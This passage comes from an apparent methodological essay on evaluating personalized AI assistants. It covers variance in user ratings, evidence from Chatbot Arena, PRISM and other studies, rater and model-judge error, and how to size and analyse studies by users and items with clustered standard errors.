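Particular tastes account for the largest part of the differences between users, about 8.5 times as much as the general tendency to answer high or low. Noise accounts for 38.8%, so a single answer predicts what the same person will say next month fairly well, but far from perfectly. Averaging two answers to each question, given on different occasions, would raise the share of the differences that lasts from 61% to about 76% (a calculation not in the paper).

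The shares depend heavily on the type of question. Noise was 25% of the variance in ten questions about which policies the participants themselves supported, and 47% in ten questions where they estimated public support for the same policies. The person effect was 19% in both sets but under 3% in the remaining 29 items.

Ahn and colleagues also analyzed 133 items from another set of studies, which people from the same pool had answered only once. The person effect was 13.4%, and the other 86.6% was taste and noise combined. With only one answer per person, they could not measure the two separately, so they assumed that the lasting share was the same as in Twin-2K-500, which gave 47.8% for particular tastes. That estimate would be 26.6% if the true retest correlation were 0.4 instead of 0.61, and 56.6% if it were 0.7.

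These figures may not carry over to ratings of AI responses. In a survey on many unrelated matters, a high answer means something different for each question, so few people answer high throughout. A high rating of a response always means the response was good, so a generous person can rate high every time, and leniency may well be much more than 6%. Noise may also be larger, because people form an opinion of a chatbot's reply while reading it, whereas many have held the same view on a policy for years.

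Comparing two responses changes the shares of leniency, taste and noise again. Someone who enjoys planning trips may give high scores to both replies to a travel query, and this taste cancels in the benefit score along with leniency, while the noise in both scores remains. Benefit scores can therefore contain a smaller share of lasting taste than the original scores, even though they are free of leniency. The survey supports the more modest conclusion that lasting differences over particular items can be several times larger than differences in general level, and that repeated answers are needed to find out whether they are.

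### Tastes for tables, emoji and accuracy

For tastes in AI responses, the largest estimate comes from the votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt and sees responses from two randomly chosen, anonymous models. The visitor can then vote for either one, call it a tie or reject both as bad. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed 128,317 of these comparisons, or "battles", from 2024 and 2025. They assume that each response has a value to the user:

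value = user's tastes × features of the response + user's liking for the model − user's accuracy weight × cost of inaccuracy + chance

The formula also includes a small adjustment for which side of the screen the response appeared on. The thirteen features include length, tables, emoji, links and hedging. Another language model scored each response's accuracy from 0 to 10. A user's taste for a feature is the average taste, plus an adjustment for the kind of prompt, plus that user's own deviation. Fradkin and colleagues assume that these deviations follow a bell curve and estimate its width.

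Value is measured in logits, which convert to probabilities. If response A is worth d logits more than response B before random variation is added, a user who doesn't reject both picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%.

| Feature | Average taste (logits) | Standard deviation across users | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (one standard deviation longer) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
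| Contains a table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Contains emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |

Nearly everyone likes longer responses at least a little, so the average user is a good guide to preferences about length. Users disagree about tables, which makes the average less useful there. A user whose taste for tables is one standard deviation above average would choose the version with a table 72% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below average would choose it 35% of the time (calculated from the estimates). However, only 6% of responses contain a table, so this taste affects few battles.

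Accuracy has the largest effect on votes overall. When two responses are otherwise alike, the average user picks one scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 in 73% of cases. But an estimated 16% of users give no weight to judged accuracy, while the user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The judge's mistakes may explain part of this spread, because a user who disagrees with a wrong accuracy score looks like one who doesn't care about accuracy.

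To estimate how much adapting to these differences could help, Fradkin and colleagues collected responses from ten models to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from the estimated distributions. The baseline always sent the response from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models on average. Choosing the response to each prompt that would best suit the average user was predicted to beat this baseline in 54% of cases. Choosing with full knowledge of each user's tastes raised the predicted win rate to 65%.

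No one voted on these choices, so both figures depend on the estimated tastes being right. The 65% also depends on having ten finished responses to choose from. When all ten came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, knowing the user's tastes still gave 61%, since ten attempts usually include one that suits the user better. Choosing a model before any response was written, based on both the prompt and the user's tastes, gave 56%.

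### How a spread can come from single votes

Each prompt on Arena gets one vote, and most visitors vote rarely. Fradkin and colleagues ignore which votes came from the same person and treat every battle as independent, as if nobody voted twice. It may seem impossible to learn from such data how much people differ.

Differences in taste can be detected from pooled votes because they change the overall win rate. Suppose response A is worth 2 logits more than response B and wins 88% of the time, and a table is then added to A. If nobody cares about tables, A still wins 88% of the time. If half of all users gain 2 logits from a table and the other half lose 2, those who like tables choose A 98% of the time and those who dislike them 50%, so A's overall share falls to 74%. The average taste for tables is zero in both cases, so the fall comes from the spread in tastes. Votes to reject both responses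 also help detect this spread, because people who dislike tables are more likely to reject a pair in which both responses contain them.

But other situations would produce the same 74%. Each user might want tables for half of their prompts and dislike them for the other half, or half of the prompts might be ones for which any user would want a table. An assistant could learn someone's taste for tables and use it the next day only if users fell into fixed camps. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate lasting differences between users from changes in one user's tastes between battles, and that all their simulations assume the differences last. They adjust for the kind of prompt, but they describe each prompt with only three numbers, and only one visitor votes on each prompt, so they can't check whether other people would have wanted the table too.

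The estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. A model that divided users into three groups by how much they care about accuracy predicted held-out votes better than the main model did, and it gave 35% of users a weight near zero on accuracy, instead of 16%. A model that allowed negative weights fit about as well as the main model and implied that 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. The predicted win rates hardly changed in either case, so they are less sensitive to the assumed shape than any estimate of how many users ignore accuracy.

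Fradkin and colleagues tested their method on 100 artificial datasets of 80,000 battles each. It recovered the larger standard deviations to within 5% on average, but was unreliable for small ones. This supports the estimation procedure but doesn't show that real voters behave as the model assumes, because the artificial votes were generated from that same model. Real votes also come disproportionately from frequent visitors, so a spread estimated from them reflects those visitors more than users in general.

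### What several conversations per person add

PRISM has far fewer votes than Arena but records who cast them. Chen and colleagues used 29,347 ratings from 1,396 participants, who had a median of six conversations each. Participants rated up to four responses to the same opening prompt. They could therefore estimate each feature's weight in a conversation, and how much of the variation in these weights came from differences between people that persisted across conversations.

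Length again showed the clearest pattern. On average, a response one standard deviation longer raised the rating by 0.23 of a participant's usual spread, and the lasting differences between participants in this effect had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter responses, the same share as on Arena. The match may be partly luck, because the PRISM participants were paid crowdworkers who rated fairly short responses from 2023 models. Still, it makes it plausible that much of the variation between Arena users in their preference for length is lasting.

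People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments on earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. This is more direct evidence of a lasting taste because it doesn't rely on the statistical model that separates the two kinds of variation. A cruder method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm lasting differences in how much weight people give length.

For most of the twelve features that Chen and colleagues studied, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as they did between people. Tables and emoji were not among the features they measured separately. If half of the Arena variance in taste for tables is temporary in the same way, the lasting standard deviation falls from 0.78 to 0.55. The average gain from giving each user their preferred format, compared with giving everyone a table, then drops from 0.24 logits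 to 0.15, by more than a third. (This calculation combines the two studies and assumes a bell curve.)

A real assistant also has to learn what each user likes. In PRISM, a model given no information about the individual correctly predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher in 65.8% of cases. Adding the most useful personal information improved this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved it by 1.11. These figures don't contradict the predicted rise in win rate from 54% to 65% on Arena, because prediction accuracy is a different measure. The simulated assistant on Arena was also given each user's exact tastes, whereas a model trained on PRISM had only about six conversations per user to learn from. When Fradkin and colleagues made their assistant learn from simulated votes instead, its win rate reached 60% after 40 comparisons per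 user, provided that the user's tastes stayed the same throughout.

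## Situations and raters as further sources of variance

Ana preferred the short travel reply in week 1 and the detailed one in week 2. The analysis counted the reversal as noise, but it may have happened because she read the first pair of replies on her phone at a station and the second at her desk. A situation is the occasion and context in which a user sees an item, including the day, the purpose and the session. If a study doesn't record situations, their effects look like chance or like differences between users.

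### Why the same user answers differently

Ana may have changed her mind. If she now wants detail about every trip, she will still want it next month, and the assistant should drop the old preference.

A user whose choices differ between sessions may have had a different purpose in each. For example, she may consistently prefer short replies on her phone and long ones at her desk. An assistant that rewrote its memory after every session would keep giving her replies that suited the previous one.

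Using the assistant may also have changed her. If the short reply in week 1 left out a visa requirement, she may no longer trust short replies. The assistant also has more information about her by week 2. Both changes result from using the system, so they are part of the effect an evaluation should measure.

Two answers from one person can't separate these explanations. If Ana chooses the short reply again the next time she is on her phone, purpose is the likely cause. To isolate changes caused by personalization, a study needs a second group that uses a generic assistant on the same schedule. The length of the study matters too. Among people surveyed twice, the general level of answers barely shifted over four weeks, but the PRISM participants who returned after two years had far more time to change their minds.

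### What a single session mixes together

Most studies see each user once. Whatever was particular to that day then affects all of the user's scores, and looks like a lasting trait. For a user's average benefit over several items in one session,

variance between users' averages = lasting user variance + user-by-situation variance + remainder variance / number of items

The user-by-situation variance is how much a person's benefit differs from one situation to another, beyond any shift that affects everybody. Averaging over more items doesn't reduce it, because all the items share the same situation.

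The earlier worked example had a user variance of 30 and a remainder of 70. Suppose the study behind it had one session per user, and 12 of the 30 really came from the situation. The coefficient for ten items seemed to be 0.81. As a measure of how well the averages would hold up on another day, it is 18/37, or 0.49. Spreading the same ten items over more sessions helps a good deal (the numbers are illustrative):

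| Sessions per user | Items per session | Coefficient for lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.60 |

Two items on each of five days are therefore better than any number of items on one day, if the aim is to find out which users benefit.

A claim about the average user is less vulnerable to differences in situation. Some users may be in a hurry and others relaxed, but these differences average out as the number of users grows, and the usual error bars already include them. But some features of a situation are the same for everyone. If all users are trying the assistant for the first time, the novelty may raise or lower every score, and adding more first-time users won't remove the shift.

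### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you*, the experiment with chatbots that had summaries of past sessions or of an intake survey, followed the same people for five consecutive days. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a platform for paid research volunteers, and randomly assigned them to the memory chatbot, the survey chatbot or a control chatbot with no personal information. Each day, participants talked with their chatbot about a new relationship topic for 15 to 20 minutes, then answered questions. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

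Each day, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. After the first session, agreement was 0.34 points lower with the memory chatbot than with the control, and 0.39 points lower with the survey chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people who are not yet used to a chatbot that seems to know them may resist its advice.

That explanation doesn't fit the memory group. Its chatbot had no past sessions to remember on the first day, so it had no more information about its users than the control did. It did have the same instructions on how to personalize as the survey chatbot, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the difference. The first-session result supports a claim about how people respond to a chatbot with those instructions when they first use it, but not a claim about the effect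 of memories.

It also does not predict what happens with longer use. Willingness to act on the advice rose by 0.08 points per session in the control group, and by 0.05 points more per session than that in the survey group. By the fifth session, the estimated gap between the survey chatbot and the control had halved to 0.19 points (calculated from the estimates). The memory group's gap shrank by about a quarter, which could be due to chance.

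Much of the change over the five days had little to do with personalization. In all three groups, people came to find the chatbot more useful and more competent, and felt closer to it. Usefulness rose by 0.14 points per session. If people had used a generic chatbot on Monday and a personalized one on Friday, that increase would have looked like an effect of personalization. The control group prevents this mistake, but because everyone used a chatbot, the design can't separate the effect of getting used to one from the effects of changing topics or answering the same questions daily.

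Memory also seemed to change how people behaved. The number of personal disclosures in a conversation rose by about 0.16 per session with the control chatbot and by about 0.25 with the memory chatbot. More disclosures give the chatbot more to remember, so its benefit in the first week may differ from its benefit after a year.

### How much of one day's rating lasts

The statistical model in *Tailored to you* includes a separate starting level and trend for each participant. For willingness to act on the advice, the variance was 1.29 for starting levels and 0.01 for trends. The paper lists the trend variance under "session", so it is easily mistaken for the variance between occasions. Day-to-day variation within a person is part of the residual, which has a variance of about 0.92. This figure can be calculated from the published effect sizes because Akbulut and colleagues divided each coefficient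 by the residual standard deviation to get them.

A little more than half of the variance between people's ratings on a single day therefore came from stable differences between them, at least over the five days. Averaging each person's ratings over all five days would raise that share to more than 85%. Because each person gave only one rating per day, the residual combines real effects of the day and its topic with inconsistency in answering. Separating the two would have required at least two ratings of comparable advice within a session.

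Trends differed more between people for closeness to the chatbot, which people reported by choosing a picture of two overlapping circles. The average increase was 0.15 points per session, but the standard deviation of the trends was about twice that. If the trends follow a bell curve, roughly three people in ten felt less close over time.

None of these figures measures how much the benefit varies between users, because each participant used only one of the three chatbots and so has no benefit score. Someone who rates everything highly adds as much to the variance of 1.29 as someone whom the advice suited. The study can compare average ratings between groups of more than 300 people. To measure how the benefit varies, each participant would have to use both a personalized and a generic chatbot, in several sessions each.

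### When users rate their own responses

In *Tailored to you*, the users rated the responses themselves. Because each user had a different rater, no analysis can separate the effect of the user from the effect of the rater. A user may give high scores because the responses suit them well or because that user is easily pleased.

If the claim is about satisfaction, a user's leniency does not need to be separated from their satisfaction. Being easily pleased is part of how satisfied someone is, and no outsider could correct it. Comparing two responses also removes general leniency. Differences between raters become a problem when satisfaction is used to measure something else, such as whether tax advice was correct or a report saved time. Users can be wrong about these, and what misleads them may differ from person to person.

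In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) saw both the value and the limits of users' own judgments. They built a tool that writes literature reviews for researchers. It infers a profile from papers the researcher selects, proposes ways to tailor the review to a query, and writes the review after the researcher has edited both. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists brought five papers and three queries of their own and judged the results.

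The participating researchers were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. Their complaints revealed nine common faults, such as profiles that used the wrong terms for someone's field or applied a point from one paper to all of that person's work. Balepur and colleagues had earlier applied 16 automatic measures to invented users, and those measures detected none of the nine faults. Only the participants could tell when a profile was accurate but irrelevant.

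But the participants also misjudged the tool. It highlighted the passages that carried out each request, and when it highlighted nothing, some people assumed that the review had no such passage, although the highlighting could have failed. Several expected the tool to save them time, but they couldn't have known that after an hour and a half. Their ratings are good evidence that they were satisfied, but weaker evidence that the tool was useful.

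The main study had no generic review for comparison, so the 73% figure doesn't show a benefit from personalization either. All five students in a pilot preferred the personalized review, but they liked the personalized and generic suggestions for tailoring it about equally often.

Personalization studies with real end users are rare. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 personalization papers from a leading language-technology conference in 2025 included one.

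### When strangers rate on the user's behalf

Once somebody else does the rating, a new source of error appears:

stranger's rating = user's own judgment + misreading shared by all strangers + this rater's own misreading + noise

Adding raters averages out the last two terms but does not reduce the shared misreading. If everyone who reads a software developer's chat history wrongly assumes that the developer would enjoy a computer-themed holiday, using a hundred raters instead of three will not correct the error.

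The "50 real users" in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* contributed only their old chat histories. Zhang and colleagues paired 47 of them with prompts from LIMA, a public collection of instructions and questions, so the users had not asked these questions themselves. The three annotators, recruited on Prolific, voted on which facts about a user were relevant to each prompt and later judged the responses that used those facts.

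Raters who did not know the users judged 54.6% of personalized responses to be no better than generic ones. The users might have been more favorable, because they know which details matter to them, or less favorable, because some of the inferred facts were wrong. Annotators had accepted fewer of the facts inferred from real chats than from synthetic ones. A typical mistake was to conclude from a single translation request that someone was learning French.

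The figure is also less precise than one would expect from 1,101 ratings, because they cover 80 pairs of responses, with each annotator rating every pair once for each relevant fact. If ratings of the same pair are highly correlated, the margin of error is about eleven points in either direction (a calculation not in the paper). The average rating was 3.18 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 strongly favors personalization, so the annotators favored the personalized responses very slightly on average.

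Treating the rank correlation of 0.325 between annotators as an ordinary correlation gives the average of three annotators a reliability of about 0.59, and the average of ten about 0.83. Averaging ten annotators would therefore give a fairly stable estimate of what strangers think, but not necessarily one closer to what the user thinks.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, recommend many more raters than is usual. Their simulations, based on datasets such as ratings of toxic posts, showed that five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, collecting up to a hundred ratings per item could be better than collecting fewer ratings on more items. This advice is sensible for toxicity, where the target is the range of opinion in a population, but the target in personalization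 is one particular person's opinion. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, a Language Interaction Lab blog post about their study, that averaging annotators into one human standard removes the differences that personalization is meant to serve.

### Model judges and the people they stand in for

The five language models that Zhang and colleagues used as judges gave average ratings from 3.41 to 4.02, compared with the annotators' 3.18. Llama 3.3 70B gave the highest ratings on average and also had the highest rank correlation with the annotators, at 0.376. Higher ratings from a judge matter if the claim is that personalized responses are better than generic ones, but much less if the judge only has to rank the responses.

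Model judges also agree with one another more than they agree with people, so adding a second model to the panel would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. When models and annotators judged which facts were relevant to a prompt, agreement averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators and 0.30 between a model and an annotator, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models marked 40 to 60% of the facts as relevant, while each annotator marked only about 20%.

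These comparisons are with strangers, whose own readings may be wrong. Balepur and colleagues compared four model judges with the users themselves. They gave each judge the material the user had seen, definitions of the possible faults and six worked examples, and asked it to predict whether the user had been satisfied. The test included two outputs that a user liked for every one that the same user disliked, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better. A judge trained on many such ratings might do so, and the participants came from one profession and tested one tool. Still, the result is poor support for replacing users with an off-the-shelf model.

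*PersEvalBench* also measures raters' mistakes, but without real users. In each of its 403 invented dialogues, the designers decided in advance how the user's history should affect the answer. In one example, a user replaces an online-only requirement with a preference for a hybrid option. A response that still follows the old requirement counts as wrong, whether or not a real person would mind.

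Two human annotators judged 100 of the scenarios one response at a time:

| Judged correctly | Human average | Best model with published results |
|---|---|---|
| Response neglects information it should use | 94.4% | 63.9% |
| Response uses information it should ignore | 56.3% | 70.0% |
| Appropriate response accepted | 94.5% | 99.0% |

The best model differs from row to row. The one that accepted 99% of appropriate responses recognized only 29% of all the faulty ones.

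The two human annotators were very good at noticing neglect but missed unwanted personalization almost half the time. This is a concern for studies that rely on outside annotators, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, because unwanted personalization is one of the main faults they try to detect. Some of the misses may be cases where the annotators disagreed with the designers about what counts as unwanted. They also decided how each piece of the user's history should be used, without seeing the designers' plan, and their agreed answers matched it in 86.3% of cases.

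### Why more items can't make up for a single judge

Even a judge with no systematic misreading limits what a benchmark can establish, if it is the only judge. Anand worked out this limit in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, with AI systems as the object of measurement. Each judge may favor some systems more than other judges do, for example because it likes their style. The variance of these leanings is the system-by-judge variance. When every judge scores every system on the same items, the error in comparing systems is

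error variance = system-by-item variance / items + system-by-judge variance / judges + remainder variance / (items × judges)

With one judge, the first and last terms shrink towards zero as items are added. The system-by-judge variance stays whole, so the generalizability coefficient can never rise above

ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

This is the same arithmetic that limited a single session per user, with the judge in the place of the situation.

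Anand estimated the variance components from about 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5. For MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, the system variance was 0.044, and the published ceiling implies a system-by-judge variance of about 0.029. With 30 items and one judge, the other sources of error add about 0.022, and the coefficient is 0.46. With 300 items, those sources would add 0.002, and the coefficient would rise to 0.58. With unlimited items, it would reach 0.60.

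The ceiling depends on which judges count as acceptable. Anand's full panel had nine, including an older model, a deliberately weak one and a second copy of one of the others. Anand considers the other six, all current models, the more realistic choice. The table also gives the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs of each judgment.

| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed |
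|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Items selected to separate systems | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |

With the nine judges, no item set can reach 0.8 with a single judge, however many items it has, but three of the four can with the six current models. The judge's instructions also matter. On matched MT-Bench material, replacing Anand's general scoring instructions with the benchmark's own template, scale and reference answers raised the nine-judge study's ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798, with one judge dropped for technical reasons.

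### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

The limit almost disappears when judges choose between two responses. Anand had four judges compare the responses of 12 systems with those of a fixed baseline model on 24 items, in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Judges evidently disagree much more about how many points a response deserves than about which of two responses is better. The estimate comes from only 11 systems with complete data, but even the lower end of the interval is above every ceiling in the table.

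The order in which responses are shown also biases comparisons. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. An evaluation should show every pair in both orders, or at least randomize the order.

*PersEvalBench* found a similar advantage for side-by-side comparison in personalization. Model judges scored the appropriate response above the faulty one in 63.0% of pairs when they rated each response separately, and chose it in 89.0% when they saw the two together. Since a benefit score is already a comparison, collecting it as a direct choice takes little extra work.

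However, a high ceiling only means that judges agree on how to rank the systems. Anand compared the judges' rankings with those of experts on a set of news summaries. Going from ten items and one judge to fifty items and nine judges raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but rank agreement with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The gap could be wider for personalization, where models share a tendency to consider too many facts relevant. Anand tested general benchmarks, where a good answer is supposed to be good for everyone, so the ceiling of 0.986 can't be applied to questions whose right answer depends on who is asking.

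Having users judge for themselves removes the misreading, and every additional user brings another judge.

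## How many users a claim of average benefit needs

A developer who can collect 1,000 judgments could ask 20 users to compare the personalized and generic responses to 50 prompts each, or ask 200 users to do so for five prompts each. Which design estimates the average benefit more precisely depends on how much benefit scores vary between users, how much they vary between prompts, and whether all users get the same prompts.

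### The error in an average

Like any other score, a benefit score is the sum of an overall average, a user effect, an item effect and a remainder. Let U be the variance of the user effects (the user variance in benefit), I the variance of the item effects, and R the variance of the remainder. Let n_u be the number of users and n_i the number of items per user.

The result of the study is the average of all the benefit scores. In a crossed design, every user judges the same items, so the average contains n_u different user effects, n_i different item effects and n_u × n_i different remainders. Averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n, and the variances of independent effects add up. This gives

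error variance, crossed = U/n_u + I/n_i + R/(n_u × n_i)

In a nested design, each user has items of their own. The study then includes n_u × n_i different items, and the item effects average out as fast as the remainders do:

error variance, nested = U/n_u + (I + R)/(n_u × n_i)

Both formulas assume random samples from large populations and that users judge for themselves. A single outside judge would add an error that adding users or items would not reduce. If each user takes part in only one session, U also includes any effects specific to that user's day.

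Adding items per user shrinks every term except U/n_u. Adding users shrinks every term in a nested design, because each new user brings new items, but in a crossed design it leaves I/n_i unchanged.

Suppose that U is 100, I is 25 and R is 900, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 100 (illustrative values). The 1,000 judgments then give these results:

| Design | Users | Items per user | Error variance | Standard error (points) | Detectable benefit (points) |
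|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 20 | 50 | 5 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 6.4 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Crossed | 200 | 5 | 0.5 + 5 + 0.9 = 6.4 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Nested | 20 | 50 | 5 + 0.93 = 5.93 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Nested | 200 | 5 | 0.5 + 0.93 = 1.43 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

The standard error is the square root of the error variance. The last column is 2.8 standard errors, the true benefit that a study would detect 80% of the time. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to reach that threshold, the true benefit must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total.

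The two crossed designs are equally imprecise, the first because it has too few users and the second because it has too few prompts. Giving the 20 users unlimited prompts would still leave an error variance of 5, as would giving the five shared prompts to unlimited users. With nested items and the same number of judgments, an evaluation with 200 users can detect a benefit half as large as an evaluation with 20 users can.

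### What psychologists found about shared items

Psychologists worked out these limits for experiments in which people respond to words or faces. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) showed that as participants are added to a crossed design, power (the probability of detecting an effect that exists) usually levels off below 100%, at a maximum that depends on the stimuli. In the example with five shared prompts, a true benefit of 3 points would reach significance at most 27% of the time, even with a million users.

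Three years later, the same researchers extended the method to nested designs in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017). Their error term for a fully crossed experiment has the same three parts as the formula above. They also show that a nested design is always more powerful than a crossed one with the same number of responses per person. If 30 people give 15 responses each, a crossed design uses 15 stimuli and a nested one uses 450.

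Personalization evaluations can often get this advantage easily by using people's own queries. When researchers have to write the prompts, they can use a compromise suggested by Judd and colleagues, in which each group of participants gets its own set of prompts. In the running example, ten groups of 20 users with five prompts per group would need only 50 prompts. The error variance would be 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the study could detect a benefit as small as 3.9 points, not much worse than the 3.3 points of the fully nested design.

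### The minimum number of users

However many items each user judges, the error variance can't fall below U/n_u. The smallest possible standard error is therefore the standard deviation (SD) of true benefit across users, which is the square root of U, divided by the square root of the number of users. Setting 2.8 of these standard errors equal to the smallest benefit of interest gives

minimum number of users = (2.8 × SD of benefit / smallest benefit of interest)²

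If the SD is 10 points, the developer needs at least 14² = 196 users to detect an average benefit of 2 points. The table gives the minimum for other values, rounded up.

| SD of benefit across users | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 196 | 49 | 22 | 8 |
| 10 | 784 | 196 | 88 | 32 |
| 15 | 1,764 | 441 | 196 | 71 |
| 20 | 3,136 | 784 | 349 | 126 |

Halving the benefit of interest quadruples the number of users, and so does doubling the SD.

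The multiplier of 2.8 is slightly too small because researchers have to estimate the SD from the same users. Adding two users to each entry corrects for this well enough, so 8 becomes 10 and 196 becomes 198. If a study's size is already fixed, the corrected multiplier is about 2.95 with 20 users and 3.8 with five. The smallest effect the nested study can detect with 20 users is therefore about 7.2 points rather than 6.8.

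These are minimums because they assume the study measures each user's true average benefit exactly. With a limited number of nested items, U in the calculation becomes U + (I + R)/n_i, the variance of the users' observed averages. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) uses the same expression for experiments in psychology and neuroscience, with trials in place of items. In the running example, detecting 2 points takes 233 users with 50 items each, 378 with ten, 559 with five, or 2,009 with one. The best combination depends on what users and judgments cost, but the study needs at least 196 users however many items each one has.

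Language-model researchers may know this calculation from benchmarks of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models, and calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 independent questions under plausible assumptions. In another of its examples, which uses a 198-question benchmark, sampling ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6 points (a calculation not in the paper). In a personalization evaluation, users correspond to the questions, and each user's items correspond to the repeated answers.

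All of this assumes that every user judges both systems. If one group uses the personalized assistant and another uses the generic one, differences in leniency between users no longer cancel out. When users' average ratings of each system have an SD of 15 points and the difference between a user's two averages has an SD of 10, detecting a 2-point benefit takes at least 882 people per group. The total of 1,764 is nine times the 196 needed when each person judges both systems.

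### Studies of real users

The formula needs the SD of true benefit, which personalization papers rarely report. A reader can instead assume values for the SD, ignore the noise in each person's average, and calculate the smallest average difference a study could detect. On that basis, the 530 people who compared models for Kirk and colleagues were enough to detect an average difference of 1.2 points if the SD was 10, and 2.4 points if it was 20. The 5.78-point gap between the individually fine-tuned model and the generic one is well above both figures, but the 1.46-point gap attributed to individual preference data is above only the first.

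Benefits as small as the second gap may be common. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators rated personalized responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only slightly higher than generic ones, and that personalization made two open-weight models' responses worse. A study designed to detect a large benefit would probably miss benefits this small.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help unprompted, is unusual in explaining its number of participants. Each participant chose between personalized and other responses several times, and the power calculation correctly treats the participant, not the choice, as the independent unit. By that calculation, the study needed 32 participants to detect a preference rate of about 74%, compared with 50% by chance. It recruited 34 and found a rate of 62%, which the paper presents as descriptive evidence rather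 than an estimate for a wider population.

The same method would require about 134 participants to detect a preference rate of 62%. But it treats each participant as making a single choice, and several choices per person give a steadier result. If the share of personalized choices had an SD of 25 percentage points across participants, about 36 participants would be enough. Neither figure is in the paper. The number needed depends heavily on the spread between participants, which a calculation based only on the preference rate leaves out.

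A study with many users can also have few in each comparison. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person worked on one question, in one of two subject areas, with one of two methods for learning preferences, and either with or without an assigned persona. Each of the eight combinations therefore had 120 people, and the precision of its result depends on that smaller number.

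### Why 1,000 judgments can be worth 173

Judgments from the same user are alike because they share that user's effect. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. In the nested example, a single benefit score has a variance of 100 + 25 + 900 = 1,025, so the average of 1,000 independent scores would have an error variance of 1.025. The actual error variance with 20 users is 5.925. Since 1,025/5.925 is about 173, the 1,000 judgments are as informative as 173 judgments from 173 different people. With 200 users, they are as informative as about 719 such judgments.

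The general rule comes from survey sampling. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that members of a cluster have in common, here 100/1,025, or about 0.098. With m judgments per user,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of judgments / design effect

With 50 judgments per user, the design effect is 5.78, which again gives the equivalent of 173 independent judgments. A correlation of only 0.098 has this large an effect because it applies to every pair of judgments from the same user, and each user has 1,225 pairs. Even unlimited judgments from the 20 users would carry no more information than 205 independent ones.

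An analyst who overlooked the clusters would calculate a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 2.4. Even if personalization had no average benefit, about 41% of studies analyzed this way would show a significant effect, positive or negative.

The standard correction is to use clustered standard errors, which Miller brought to the attention of people who evaluate language models. For every pair of scores in the same cluster, the correction multiplies their deviations from the overall average and adds the product to the usual error variance. If scores within a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller's clusters were groups of related questions. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times in MGSM, which translates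 the same math problems into several languages.

In a personalization evaluation, the clusters are users. When every user judges the same number of items, the standard error of the average benefit is the SD of the users' average scores divided by the square root of the number of users. Software can handle uneven numbers. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), for example, describes a Python library that calculates an interval by resampling whole clusters. The library's power calculator calculates the number of items needed, so a researcher would have to work out the number of users separately.

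Clustering by user is enough when each user has their own items, but not when users share the same items. With 200 users and five shared prompts, clustering by user gives a standard error of 1.2, which is right for a claim about those five prompts. For a claim about prompts in general, the standard error is 2.5, because another five prompts might have given a different result.

### Too few clusters to measure

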